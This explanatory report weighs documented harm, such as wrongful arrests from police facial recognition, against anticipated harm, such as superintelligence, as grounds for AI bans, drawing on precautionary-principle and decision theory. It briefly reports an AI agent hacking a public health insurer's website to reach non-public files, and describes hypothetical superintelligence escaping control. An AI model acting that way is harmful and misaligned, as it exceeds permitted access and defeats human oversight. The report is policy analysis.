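# Documented harm and anticipated harm as grounds for banning AI

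## Two grounds for banning AI

A ban is a legal rule that forbids something outright rather than allowing it under conditions. Campaigners, scientists and legislators have proposed many bans for artificial intelligence (AI). Some concern uses of AI that already have recorded victims. Others concern systems that nobody has built, above all superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. The evidence for these two kinds of ban looks very different, and people who accept one kind often doubt the other.

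In May 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its Louisiana affiliate called on New Orleans to end all police use of live facial recognition, software that compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. A private network, Project NOLA, had fitted more than 200 cameras in the city with such software. The ACLU cited the case of Randal Reid, whom police arrested on a Louisiana warrant after a false match, although he had never been to the state. The ACLU acknowledged that Reid's arrest followed a search with a still image, but argued that live scanning multiplies the same danger. Its case for a ban therefore used documented harm in one setting to anticipate harm in another.

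In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which would keep the prohibition until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. The institute's reasons range from lost jobs and civil liberties to human extinction. All of these are anticipated harms, since superintelligence does not exist.

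### Harm, expected harm and wrongs without injury

Documented harm is injury or loss that has happened to identifiable people and can be traced to an AI system, such as Reid's arrest. Anticipated harm is injury or loss that has not happened but that people expect based on argument, tests or forecasts.

Some opponents of facial recognition rely on neither documented nor anticipated harm. They argue that a practice can be wrong in itself because it violates a right, even if no one can show an injury. Jasleen Chaggar, a legal officer at the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, argues in *Legal framework arrives too late after expansion of 'indiscriminate' live facial recognition* that a live camera treats every passer-by as a suspect, contrary to the presumption of innocence. On her view, the police wrong a pedestrian whose face the system scans and deletes within a second, even though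 the pedestrian loses no money and spends no time in custody.

Campaign texts tend to mix the rights argument with arguments from harm. Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, lists wrongful arrests and higher error rates for darker-skinned people, and separately calls mass live scanning "antithetical to democratic society". If a system never misidentified anybody, the argument from democratic freedom would still apply even though the argument from wrongful arrests would not. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, states the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous in police hands "whether it is fully accurate or not".

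More data on injuries cannot settle this kind of claim, though courts can rule on parts of it. In April 2026 the High Court in London dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. The judges found that the revised policy set sufficient legal constraints. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case thinks* that the court considered only the legal issues the claimants raised, so the ruling leaves much of the moral argument unresolved.

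The rights ground also fits badly with how most governments approach AI. The legal scholar Kaminski observes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that risk regulation usually assumes people will adopt a technology despite its harms, and then tries to repair the technology. It works best on problems regulators can quantify. An objection to being watched at all is hard to quantify, and an agency that asks only how to lower an error rate may never consider it.

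### Uses and capabilities

A use ban forbids applying AI to a given purpose, such as identifying people in public by their faces. A capability ban forbids building or releasing systems that can do a given thing, regardless of how people use them. Campaigners also speak of red lines, which are limits on a use or on a system's behaviour that nobody should ever cross. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, gives mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples for uses, and self-replication and help with weapons of mass destruction as examples for behaviours. It does not endorse any particular list.

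Limits on use and limits on behaviour differ in whom the law addresses and when. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of the forum's council on AI, governments would enforce limits on use mainly through penalties after a violation, as they do with other human conduct. For limits on behaviour, developers would also have to meet requirements before release. The same worry can lead to either kind of rule. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, gives the example of surveillance. A limit on use would bar a city from deploying AI to watch public spaces, while a limit on behaviour would require an AI system to refuse to track its owner's neighbours even when the owner asks.

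A behavioural red line is somewhat narrower than a capability ban. It lets a developer build a system that could break into computers, as long as the system reliably doesn't. If the developer cannot show this, the two rules have much the same effect.

Use bans and capability bans can each rest on documented or anticipated harm, and all four combinations occur. The opening pair of proposals illustrates two of them, a use ban based on documented harm and a capability ban based on anticipated harm.

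| | Documented harm | Anticipated harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Use ban** | Intimate images of real people, made without their consent | AI in nuclear command |
| **Capability ban** | Agents that break into computer systems | Superintelligence |

The victim of an AI-generated intimate image is the person pictured. Nuclear command is also a use of AI, and the *Global Call* asks states never to hand launch decisions to an AI system, although no AI system has ever started a nuclear exchange. Anyone who supports that ban accepts that a law may rest on anticipated harm, at least where the harm would be vast and few people defend the use.

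Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, fit their cell less neatly. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, that June and had reached non-public files. The intrusion is documented, but an injured individual is harder to identify. Some such cases are better described as near misses, events that could have caused grave harm but did not. The *Global Call* proposes a prohibition aimed at a larger danger, the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure.

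Some arguments also use evidence from one cell to support a ban in another. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence. Their press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, cites recent hacking by AI models in support. Those incidents are evidence about present systems, so using them to support a ban on superintelligence requires a further argument that more capable successors will do the same thing on a scale that nobody can contain.

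Definitions of superintelligence differ. The Future of Life Institute defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would also include systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so a ban using its definition would apply sooner and cover more systems.

### Who must prove what

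A new technology is ordinarily lawful until somebody persuades a legislature to ban it, so the burden of proof is on those who want the ban. The precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat, weakens this default, and some versions shift the burden to those who want to proceed.

Both of the opening proposals put some of the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. The ACLU demanded that New Orleans end live scanning and asked for a moratorium on facial recognition until robust safeguards exist. The superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition on development until scientists agree that it is safe.

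The standard of proof, meaning how much developers have to show, is a separate matter. The OECD post borrows its standard from nuclear power, where an operator must demonstrate an extraordinarily low probability of failure before switching on a plant, even if nobody yet knows how to design one that safe. The post also concedes that developers of current language-model systems probably could not prove that their systems will stay within a red line. Russell, who signed the superintelligence statement, says in Hardin's release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Whether that is true depends on the standard, because a condition works as a ban for as long as no developer can meet it. The statement does not specify how broad a consensus it requires or who would judge.

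Some disputes over evidence come from confusing hazard with risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk also includes how likely and how large the harm is. Face-matching software that sometimes picks the wrong person is a hazard wherever police install it, but the risk depends on how many faces it scans and what officers do after an alert. Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary, an English force, scanned 406,001 faces in 20 deployments over a year, Biometric Update reports. At a hypothetical rate of one false alert per 10,000 scans, the force would have had about 40 false alerts that year, while a force that scanned 4,000 faces with the same software could expect fewer than one.

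The size of the harm varies as well. After a live camera mistook Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, for someone else, officers in London stopped him and threatened him with arrest. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after police in Maryland relied on a false match, as Yu and Wessler recount in *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*. For superintelligence, the claim that nobody knows how to control such a system describes a hazard. Estimating the risk also requires a probability, and there are no past cases from which to calculate one.

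Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds beyond what people could already do without it. Witnesses picked out innocent strangers long before computers could match faces, so a list of wrongful arrests does not by itself show how many face recognition software added. Yu and Wessler count fourteen known cases in the United States and give a reason to think the software added some. It is designed to find lookalikes, and when police place a lookalike in a photo lineup among people who resemble the suspect less, the witness tends to choose the lookalike. At least seven of the wrongful arrests happened this way. For a model that gives advice on making a pathogen, the comparison is with what a user could learn from textbooks and search engines. The comparison is harder for superintelligence, because people have never had anything similar.

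### Two ways to be wrong

A legislature that decides under uncertainty can make two errors, which harm different people. It can forbid something harmless (a needless ban) or permit something harmful (a missed ban).

| Error | Who pays: police facial recognition | Who pays: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Needless ban** | Crime victims, when police fail to find a wanted person | People who would have gained from its discoveries; developers and their investors |
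| **Missed ban** | People whom police detain on a false match | Possibly everyone, including people who never used AI |

The Metropolitan Police credits live facial recognition with 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, which gives some idea of what London might lose from a needless ban. The figure is an upper estimate, because officers would have found some of those people by other means. Police can also count arrests that the system didn't prompt. Suffolk police reported four arrests from three operations in August 2026, but two came during a deployment in which the system raised no alert. The arrests also have to be weighed against the harm to people like Williams, who lost her job as well as her liberty.

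A city that wrongly permits facial recognition can reverse its decision, though the people already arrested will have been harmed. Advocates of a superintelligence ban argue that a government could not reverse the same mistake, and the OECD post argues that fines and liability cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who signed the statement, says in the same release that advances in AI could unlock solutions to major global problems. A needless ban would therefore also do harm by delaying those solutions and, if it were permanent, by forgoing any benefits that only a superintelligence could provide.

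### Who wants which ban

Rights and reliability critics object to AI because it violates rights or fails at its task. The most visible are the civil liberties organisations: the Electronic Frontier Foundation; the ACLU, where Nathan Freed Wessler works on surveillance; and Big Brother Watch, directed by Silkie Carlo. In New York, a coalition of 27 organisations, including Amnesty International and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, campaigns for bans on facial recognition by police, landlords and schools, according to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. The critics also include academics such as Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who persistently criticises the reliability of language models, and Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California, who studies the social harms of AI.

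Catastrophic-risk advocates want the law to prevent AI from causing mass death or human extinction. They include the Future of Life Institute, whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, the Center for AI Safety, and the campaign group PauseAI. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies current systems, give the group scientific credibility. Some advocates work at AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, both endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

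The two groups overlap. Marcus, Crawford, Hinton, Bengio and PauseAI all signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The economist Daron Acemoğlu signed both that call and the superintelligence statement. A person can consistently think that police should stop scanning faces and that laboratories should not build superintelligence. The labels in this report therefore describe kinds of argument better than groups of people.

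Many reliability critics prefer regulation to a ban, and even groups with uncompromising slogans often ask for less than prohibition. Carlo, in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, wants police to reserve live facial recognition for "the most serious cases". Big Brother Watch also accepts that searches of recorded images may have a place if the law limits them as it limits DNA and fingerprints. Computer Weekly reports that twelve British rights groups have urged the government to prohibit live recognition except for strictly defined policing purposes. Whether that amounts to a ban with exceptions or a licence with strict conditions depends on how many purposes are allowed.

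## The precautionary principle and its critics

Governments first wrote precaution into law to protect the environment. In the mid-1970s, West Germany built its environmental policy on the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a forerunner of the precautionary principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that variations on the idea had appeared in at least fourteen international documents. Their wordings differ so much that a legislator could cite one to support a ban on superintelligence and another to support only further research.

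### Rio and Wingspread

At a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments adopted a declaration whose fifteenth principle bars states from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against "threats of serious or irreversible damage". A government can still refuse to act because the measure costs too much or the damage would be slight.

In January 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger text than the Rio principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents the core formulation of the Wingspread text alongside the Rio principle. The participants dropped the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible, so any threat of harm to health or the environment counts. They wrote that precautionary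 measures "should be taken", whereas the Rio text only forbids an argument for delay. They also placed the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. They did not mention cost, although they wanted decision-makers to examine every alternative, including no action.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shifting the burden of proof requires a developer to show safety up to some threshold, which people still have to agree on. It is a common misconception that the developer must prove safety with certainty. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri gives a practical reason for the shift. A company that may sell its product until somebody proves harm could prefer not to know whether the product is safe, and requiring the company to show safety gives it a motive to find out.

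The philosopher Neil Manson proposed in 2002 that every version of the principle has the same three parts. A damage condition specifies which harms count. A knowledge condition specifies how much evidence is needed that the activity could cause such a harm. A remedy specifies what to do when both conditions hold.

Neither the Rio nor the Wingspread text specifies prohibition as the remedy. Sunstein cites another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, who distinguishes four versions of the principle, only one of which is prohibitory. Under the first and mildest, uncertainty does not prevent a government from regulating. The second requires a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires people to use the best available technology unless they can show that their activity poses no appreciable risk, and the fourth forbids the activity unless they can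 show the same thing. For live facial recognition, a margin of safety might mean a stricter matching threshold, and best available technology might mean the most accurate software on the market, but only the fourth version would require removing the cameras.

| | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rio Declaration** | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Full scientific certainty not needed | No postponing of cost-effective measures |
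| **Wingspread statement** | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures; proponent bears the burden of proof |
| **Stewart's prohibitory version** | Substantial harm | Uncertain potential for harm | Prohibition unless proponents show no appreciable risk |
| **Superintelligence statement (2025)** | Harms ranging from lost jobs to extinction | No broad scientific consensus on safety | Prohibition until there is consensus and public support |

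The superintelligence statement is closest to the prohibitory version of the precautionary principle. A campaigner who cites the Rio Declaration to support the statement therefore also has to argue that the remedy should be a ban.

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) observe in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* that there is no agreed wording of the principle, so officials can be suspected of picking whichever version suits their decision. One solution is to link the threat, the evidence and the remedy. The economist Alan Randall suggests that stronger evidence of a more serious threat should call for a more powerful remedy. Sunstein describes a similar scale for weak versions of the principle, in which weak evidence supports more research, somewhat stronger evidence supports telling the public, and still stronger evidence supports regulatory controls.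 A ban would be at the far end of either scale.

### A principle that forbids every option

Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the principle as truisms, though useful ones when industries demand unambiguous proof of harm. He objects to the strong version, under which government must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. To avoid attacking a rule that nobody holds, he assumes that a risk must first pass some minimal test of scientific plausibility.

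Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all" because regulation creates risks of its own. An agency that keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease. If a possible risk to health is enough to forbid an action, the agency can neither approve the drug nor withhold it.

The same reasoning applies to both bans described at the start of this report, since either could lead to deaths. Police might miss a violent man, and new medical treatments might arrive late. If applied consistently, the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids these bans as well as the activities they are meant to stop.

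Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people think the principle gives guidance. People feel losses more keenly than gains they never received. They tend to believe that nature is benign and technology dangerous, and they worry most about hazards that come easily to mind. They often ignore how probable a bad outcome is and overlook the side effects of regulation. A legislator may remember Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in a Maryland jail, and never think of a crime victim whose attacker the police failed to identify. These tendencies explain why the harms of a technology get more attention than the harms of banning it, but they do not show that the harms of banning it are greater.

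Randall replies that Sunstein has attacked a version few people defend. The principle leads to paralysis only if even the smallest risk triggers it and the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most official texts require a serious threat, and in many historical cases those risks were far from equal.

Limiting the principle to serious harm does not remove the difficulty for superintelligence, because a ban that long delayed cures for cancer and heart disease, which kill millions of people a year, would also do serious harm. Narrowing the damage condition to human extinction makes the principle's implications clearer, since even a very large number of preventable deaths would not cause extinction. The best-known replies to Sunstein all narrow the principle, but they narrow different parts of it.

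### Choosing the best worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner bases his version of the precautionary principle on maximin, a rule for choosing without probabilities. It selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, the rule gives strange results. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is better than 5. If the favourable scenario had a probability of 99%, the first option would be worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

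Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he draws from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under discussion are realistic.

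Live facial recognition does not meet these conditions. A police force that counts its scans and false alerts can estimate how often the software will lead officers to pursue the wrong person, so a legislator does not need a rule for deciding without probabilities.

Superintelligence fits better, because extinction is unacceptable and nobody can derive its probability from past cases. People disagree about whether the threat is realistic and about how much the possible gains matter. A healthy person might give up the gains without much regret, while someone with an incurable disease might care about little else. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads Gardiner's condition about gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. Extinction meets the condition on that reading, but only for people who already believe that no gain could make up for it.

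A maximin argument for caution also requires the cautious option to have a better worst case than the alternative. If twenty countries ban superintelligence and a laboratory in another country builds it anyway, the worst case is the same as it would be without the ban, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. Gardiner's rule therefore supports a ban only if the ban would prevent development nearly everywhere.

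The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives an example in which a precaution may fail. A lake seems to be dying, and officials could treat it with iron acetate. Some scientists think the treatment would save the lake, others think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die either way. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the harm to animals that drink the treated water counts as −5.

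| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treat** | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice because its worst outcome is −12, while the worst outcome of treatment is −17. A rival rule, minimax regret, favors the choice with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best choice in the same column. Treating the lake falls short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so treatment is better under this rule. Hansson considers maximin the truly precautionary rule, while the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. A ban on AI, like the iron acetate treatment, has drawbacks and may not prevent the harm, so two people who both call themselves cautious can disagree about it.

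Some critics think Gardiner's rule adds nothing. Greg Bognar argues that someone who treats unknown outcomes as equally likely and picks the option with the best average will reach the same decisions wherever the rule applies. But the probabilities then depend on how people list the outcomes. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is a half. Dividing "no catastrophe" into "great benefit" and "small benefit" reduces it to a third. Assigning odds this way is an example of what Hansson calls the tuxedo fallacy, the mistake of treating the world as a casino with known odds.

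*There is no core to precaution* instead argues that several practices used in navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's rule, and that it makes little sense to look for one formula. If that is right, a legislature would do better to borrow methods that have worked for comparable dangers, although it is hard to say which dangers are comparable to superintelligence.

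*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving the worst case special weight. Under ambiguity aversion, people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Risk avoidance gives bad outcomes extra weight simply because they are bad. Someone who supports a ban only because the odds are unclear should reconsider it once they become clear, but someone who supports it to avoid risk may want to keep it even if scientists establish that the danger is small.

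### Proportionality and consistency

The philosopher Daniel Steel begins with a rule close to the Rio Declaration's, that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. An official applying the rule must specify the harm, the required knowledge and the precaution. To keep these choices from being arbitrary, Steel requires proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. A version of the principle is consistent if it does not also recommend against the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

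The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedure in which an official first chooses a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as harm. The official then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent results.

This answers Sunstein, because Steel rejects any version of the principle that forbids both the activity and the ban. It is less clear which versions remain for superintelligence. Suppose the goal is to avoid human extinction, and the official accepts any coherent account of how it might happen. Advocates of a ban can explain how a superintelligence might escape control and kill everyone. Opponents can describe how law-abiding laboratories might stop while a secret military project continues and loses control of its system. They can also describe an engineered pandemic that only a superintelligence could have stopped.

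The official would have to raise the standard of evidence, perhaps by asking for experimental support for each step. If only the advocates' account meets that standard, Steel's method supports precaution. If all the accounts meet it or all fail, the method does not support a ban. Steel's requirement stops either side from demanding proof of the catastrophe the other predicts while assuming its own, but it does not settle the dispute.

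Steel's efficiency requirement makes a ban harder to justify, because a licence granted only after developers demonstrate safety might meet the same target with fewer drawbacks. For police facial recognition, a rule against arresting anyone based on a match might prevent most wrongful arrests while leaving the software in use. However, the rule would not help people whose target is to walk through a city without being scanned. Steel explains how officials should pursue a target, but they still need a political or moral argument for choosing it.

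### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

Sunstein later offered his own precautionary principle. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that it makes sense to take precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. One reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Another is that politicians delay when the costs of precaution are immediate and the benefits are in the distant future. He also relies on the distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. Such uncertainty is often called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, and *Knightian Uncertainty* mentions artificial intelligence as a possible example.

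The principle avoids paralysis in most cases because few regulations threaten a catastrophe. But Sunstein's reasons for it support different remedies. If people underestimate the expected value of a catastrophe, officials should calculate it properly. They can't do that under Knightian uncertainty, because they have no probability to use.

Sunstein has not resolved this tension. *Maximin* (2020) concludes that eliminating the worst case is generally a bad basis for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but sets out four conditions under which that approach would be attractive. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then recommend the same thing. Sunstein described the closing paragraphs of *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision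 theorists.

Opponents of facial recognition cannot rely on a precautionary principle reserved for catastrophes, because a wrongful arrest, though a grave injustice, is not a catastrophe in Sunstein's sense. They can turn instead to an account of precaution based on consent. The philosophers Anton Petrenko and Dan McArthur illustrate this account with Russian roulette. A man may point the gun at his own head if he thinks the gamble worthwhile, but not at someone who has not agreed to play, even if the chance of a shot is one in many millions.

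Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar use this idea to answer people who deny that we have a special obligation to be cautious. Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska, for instance, defend a "proactionary" approach, which holds that humanity thrives by innovating and learning from its mistakes. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar concede that not every good decision is cautious, since people admire heroes for putting gains ahead of safety. But they argue that precaution becomes an obligation when somebody imposes the risk on others without their consent.

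The argument from consent applies to a pedestrian filmed by a police camera and to everyone who would live alongside a superintelligence. It also applies to people whom a ban would harm. A patient who dies waiting for a treatment that the ban delayed did not consent to the ban either. One could reply that causing harm is worse than failing to help, as many people believe, but the argument would then depend heavily on that belief.

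### Which catastrophes are plausible

Manson raised a problem that affects any principle triggered by the mere possibility of catastrophe. With enough imagination, anybody can connect any activity to a disaster. Someone might claim that police cameras will lead, through a chain of misunderstandings, to nuclear war, and nobody could prove the chain impossible. Someone else could tell an equally elaborate story in which removing the cameras leads to catastrophe.

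Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for believing in God, has the same weakness. An infinite reward seems to make belief a good bet however unlikely it is that God exists. The usual objection is that we can also imagine a god who punishes believers, and with infinite stakes on both sides, the argument gives no reason to choose either belief or disbelief.

Precaution therefore needs a plausibility threshold. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that scholars of the principle, despite their other disagreements, seem to agree that a threat has to be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. David Resnik, another philosopher, lists signs of plausibility that include coherence, explanatory power, simplicity, precision, and analogy or precedent. He distinguishes plausibility from probability, since a scientist can find a threat plausible and still be almost certain that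 it will never happen.

The story that connects police cameras with nuclear war fails Resnik's test because it has no precedent and explains nothing. The case against superintelligence does better because its advocates can argue by analogy from existing agents that broke into computer systems, although the loss of control they fear has no precedent.

A plausibility threshold excludes fanciful threats, but it does not rank the ones that remain. If banning AI and allowing it both carry plausible dangers, a legislator still has to decide which danger is greater.

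### Weighing a ban in numbers

Cost-benefit analysis makes this comparison by multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability. For a ban, the rule can be written as follows:

**ban when p × e × L > B**

Here p is the probability that the harm occurs without a ban, and e is the share of the harm that the ban would prevent. L is the loss if the harm occurs, and B is the cost of the ban, including forgone benefits. L and B must be in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

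In two invented cases, a ban would cause losses of 100. In the documented case, the harm is already happening and will continue, so its probability, p, is 1. The ban would prevent 80% of a loss of 150, so its expected benefit is 1 × 0.8 × 150 = 120. This exceeds 100, so the legislature should enact the ban.

In the anticipated case, the loss would be 100,000 and the ban would prevent half of it. The ban is worthwhile if p × 50,000 is greater than 100, so p must exceed 0.2%.

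| Case | p | e | L | p × e × L | B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Documented** | 100% | 0.8 | 150 | 120 | 100 | Ban |
| **Anticipated, low estimate** | 0.1% | 0.5 | 100,000 | 50 | 100 | No ban |
| **Anticipated, high estimate** | 1% | 0.5 | 100,000 | 500 | 100 | Ban |

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 1% both consider it very unlikely, yet they reach opposite decisions. An insurer could settle a similar disagreement about car accidents by counting the accidents among thousands of drivers. Experts publish estimates for AI, but these are judgements that cannot be checked this way, because there is no record of other civilisations that built a superintelligence.

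If the ban prevented only 5% of the harm, because most laboratories moved abroad, the break-even probability would rise from 0.2% to 2%. If instead the loss, L, were ten times larger, it would fall to 0.02%. An advocate who can choose L freely can therefore justify almost any ban, which is a numerical form of Manson's objection.

Documented harm is firmer ground for a ban than anticipated harm in one respect. A record of people harmed shows that the harm occurs, so p is close to 1 if nothing has changed since. But the record does not show how much of the harm a ban would prevent. With p at 1 and L at 150, a ban that costs 100 has to prevent at least two thirds of the loss to be worthwhile. Suppose a city forbids its police to use facial recognition, and officers ask a state agency to run their searches instead. The ban might then prevent half the harm, saving 75 at a cost of 100, and would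 not be justified under the rule.

A list of victims also cannot show what benefits a ban would give up. The Metropolitan Police's count of arrests with live facial recognition gives only an upper estimate of those benefits, B. If a better count raised B from 100 to 130, the ban based on documented harm would not be justified even if it prevented 80% of the harm. L should include only the marginal risk, which excludes wrongful arrests that would have happened without any software.

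Some writers think a separate precautionary principle is unnecessary when probabilities are available, since a large enough L already makes the rule cautious. But for anticipated harm, those probabilities are missing. Farber (2022) warns in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that cost-benefit analysis becomes difficult when nobody can quantify the likelihood of a catastrophe, and gives runaway AI as an example. An analyst may then leave the catastrophe out, which has the same effect as setting p to zero.

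Hansson's more general criticism is that the sum ignores who is harmed and who benefits. It would count the arrests of wanted people in London against the imprisonment of an innocent woman as if one person experienced both. People who think that scanning a crowd violates a right will reject the comparison whatever the four numbers are.

### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results is the wrong way to assess the risk of ruin. They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery, such as the extinction of a species. A gambler who loses all his money is ruined because he cannot keep playing to win it back.

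A small chance of ruin becomes a large one if people take it often enough. If the chance is p in any one year, the chance of surviving that year is 1 − p. The chance of surviving n years in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of ruin at some point in those years is

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If the risk of ruin is 1% a year, the chance of surviving 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The chance of ruin is therefore about 39% over 50 years, and it rises to 63% over a century. Taleb and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They answer the objection that a particular gamble is a one-off by arguing that if it is reasonable to take the gamble once, it will seem just as reasonable to take the next one.

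They also argue that ruin is an infinite loss, because the destruction lasts for all future time, while the gains from an activity are always finite. In the notation used above, L is infinite and B is finite, so p × e × L exceeds B for any p above zero, however small.

Taleb and colleagues reject the argument that a danger is unreal because it has not yet materialised, since evidence of ruin arrives too late for anyone to use. A legislature that accepts only documented harm as grounds for a ban will eventually deal with wrongful arrests, but it can never prevent an extinction.

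They apply the principle only to harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone, and consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis adequate for local harm. They would severely limit genetically modified organisms, which they see as a threat of global harm, but regard the damage from nuclear energy as comparatively limited and well understood. By their criteria, an uncontrollable superintelligence calls for precaution, while ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough for a city's facial recognition cameras.

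The formula assumes that the risk stays the same every year, which may not be true of AI. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year and then halves every year as engineers learn to make systems safer. The total chance of ruin then never exceeds 2%, even over an unlimited period. If instead each new system is more capable than the last and harder to control, the yearly risk could rise, and the formula would understate the danger. So the dispute returns to the empirical question of whether safety methods improve faster than capabilities.

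A deeper problem with the argument from infinite cost is that it gives no reason to prefer a ban that reduces the risk of ruin without eliminating it. Halving a yearly risk of 1% would lower the chance of ruin over 50 years from about 39% to about 22%, which most people would count as a strong reason for a ban. But if ruin has infinite cost, the expected cost is infinite with or without the ban. To prefer the lower chance, one still has to compare probabilities.

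Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this by treating some dangers as practically impossible. The earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so they do not count such variations as ruin problems. This plausibility threshold, based on experience, favours leaving superintelligence unbuilt, since humanity has survived without it so far. But the argument is weaker than it sounds, because people have lived with nuclear weapons and genetic engineering for less than a century, and a world without superintelligence would still contain both.

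### Irreversible harm and open options

One argument for precaution rests on the value of keeping options open, and it requires neither infinite losses nor any special fear of bad outcomes. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a reversible choice has extra value over an irreversible one when people are uncertain and expect to learn more later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rain forest. Its owners can leave it standing now and still cut it down next year, but they can hardly restore it once they have cut it down.

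Suppose a new system is equally likely to bring a gain of 100 or an irreversible loss of 60. Allowing it today is worth 20 on average, so a legislature that looks only at averages would allow it. Suppose also that a pause would cause a loss of 10, and that research during the pause would reveal which outcome to expect. The legislature could then permit the system only if it proved safe. It would gain 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 50, or 40 after subtracting the loss from the pause, which is twice the value of allowing the system immediately.

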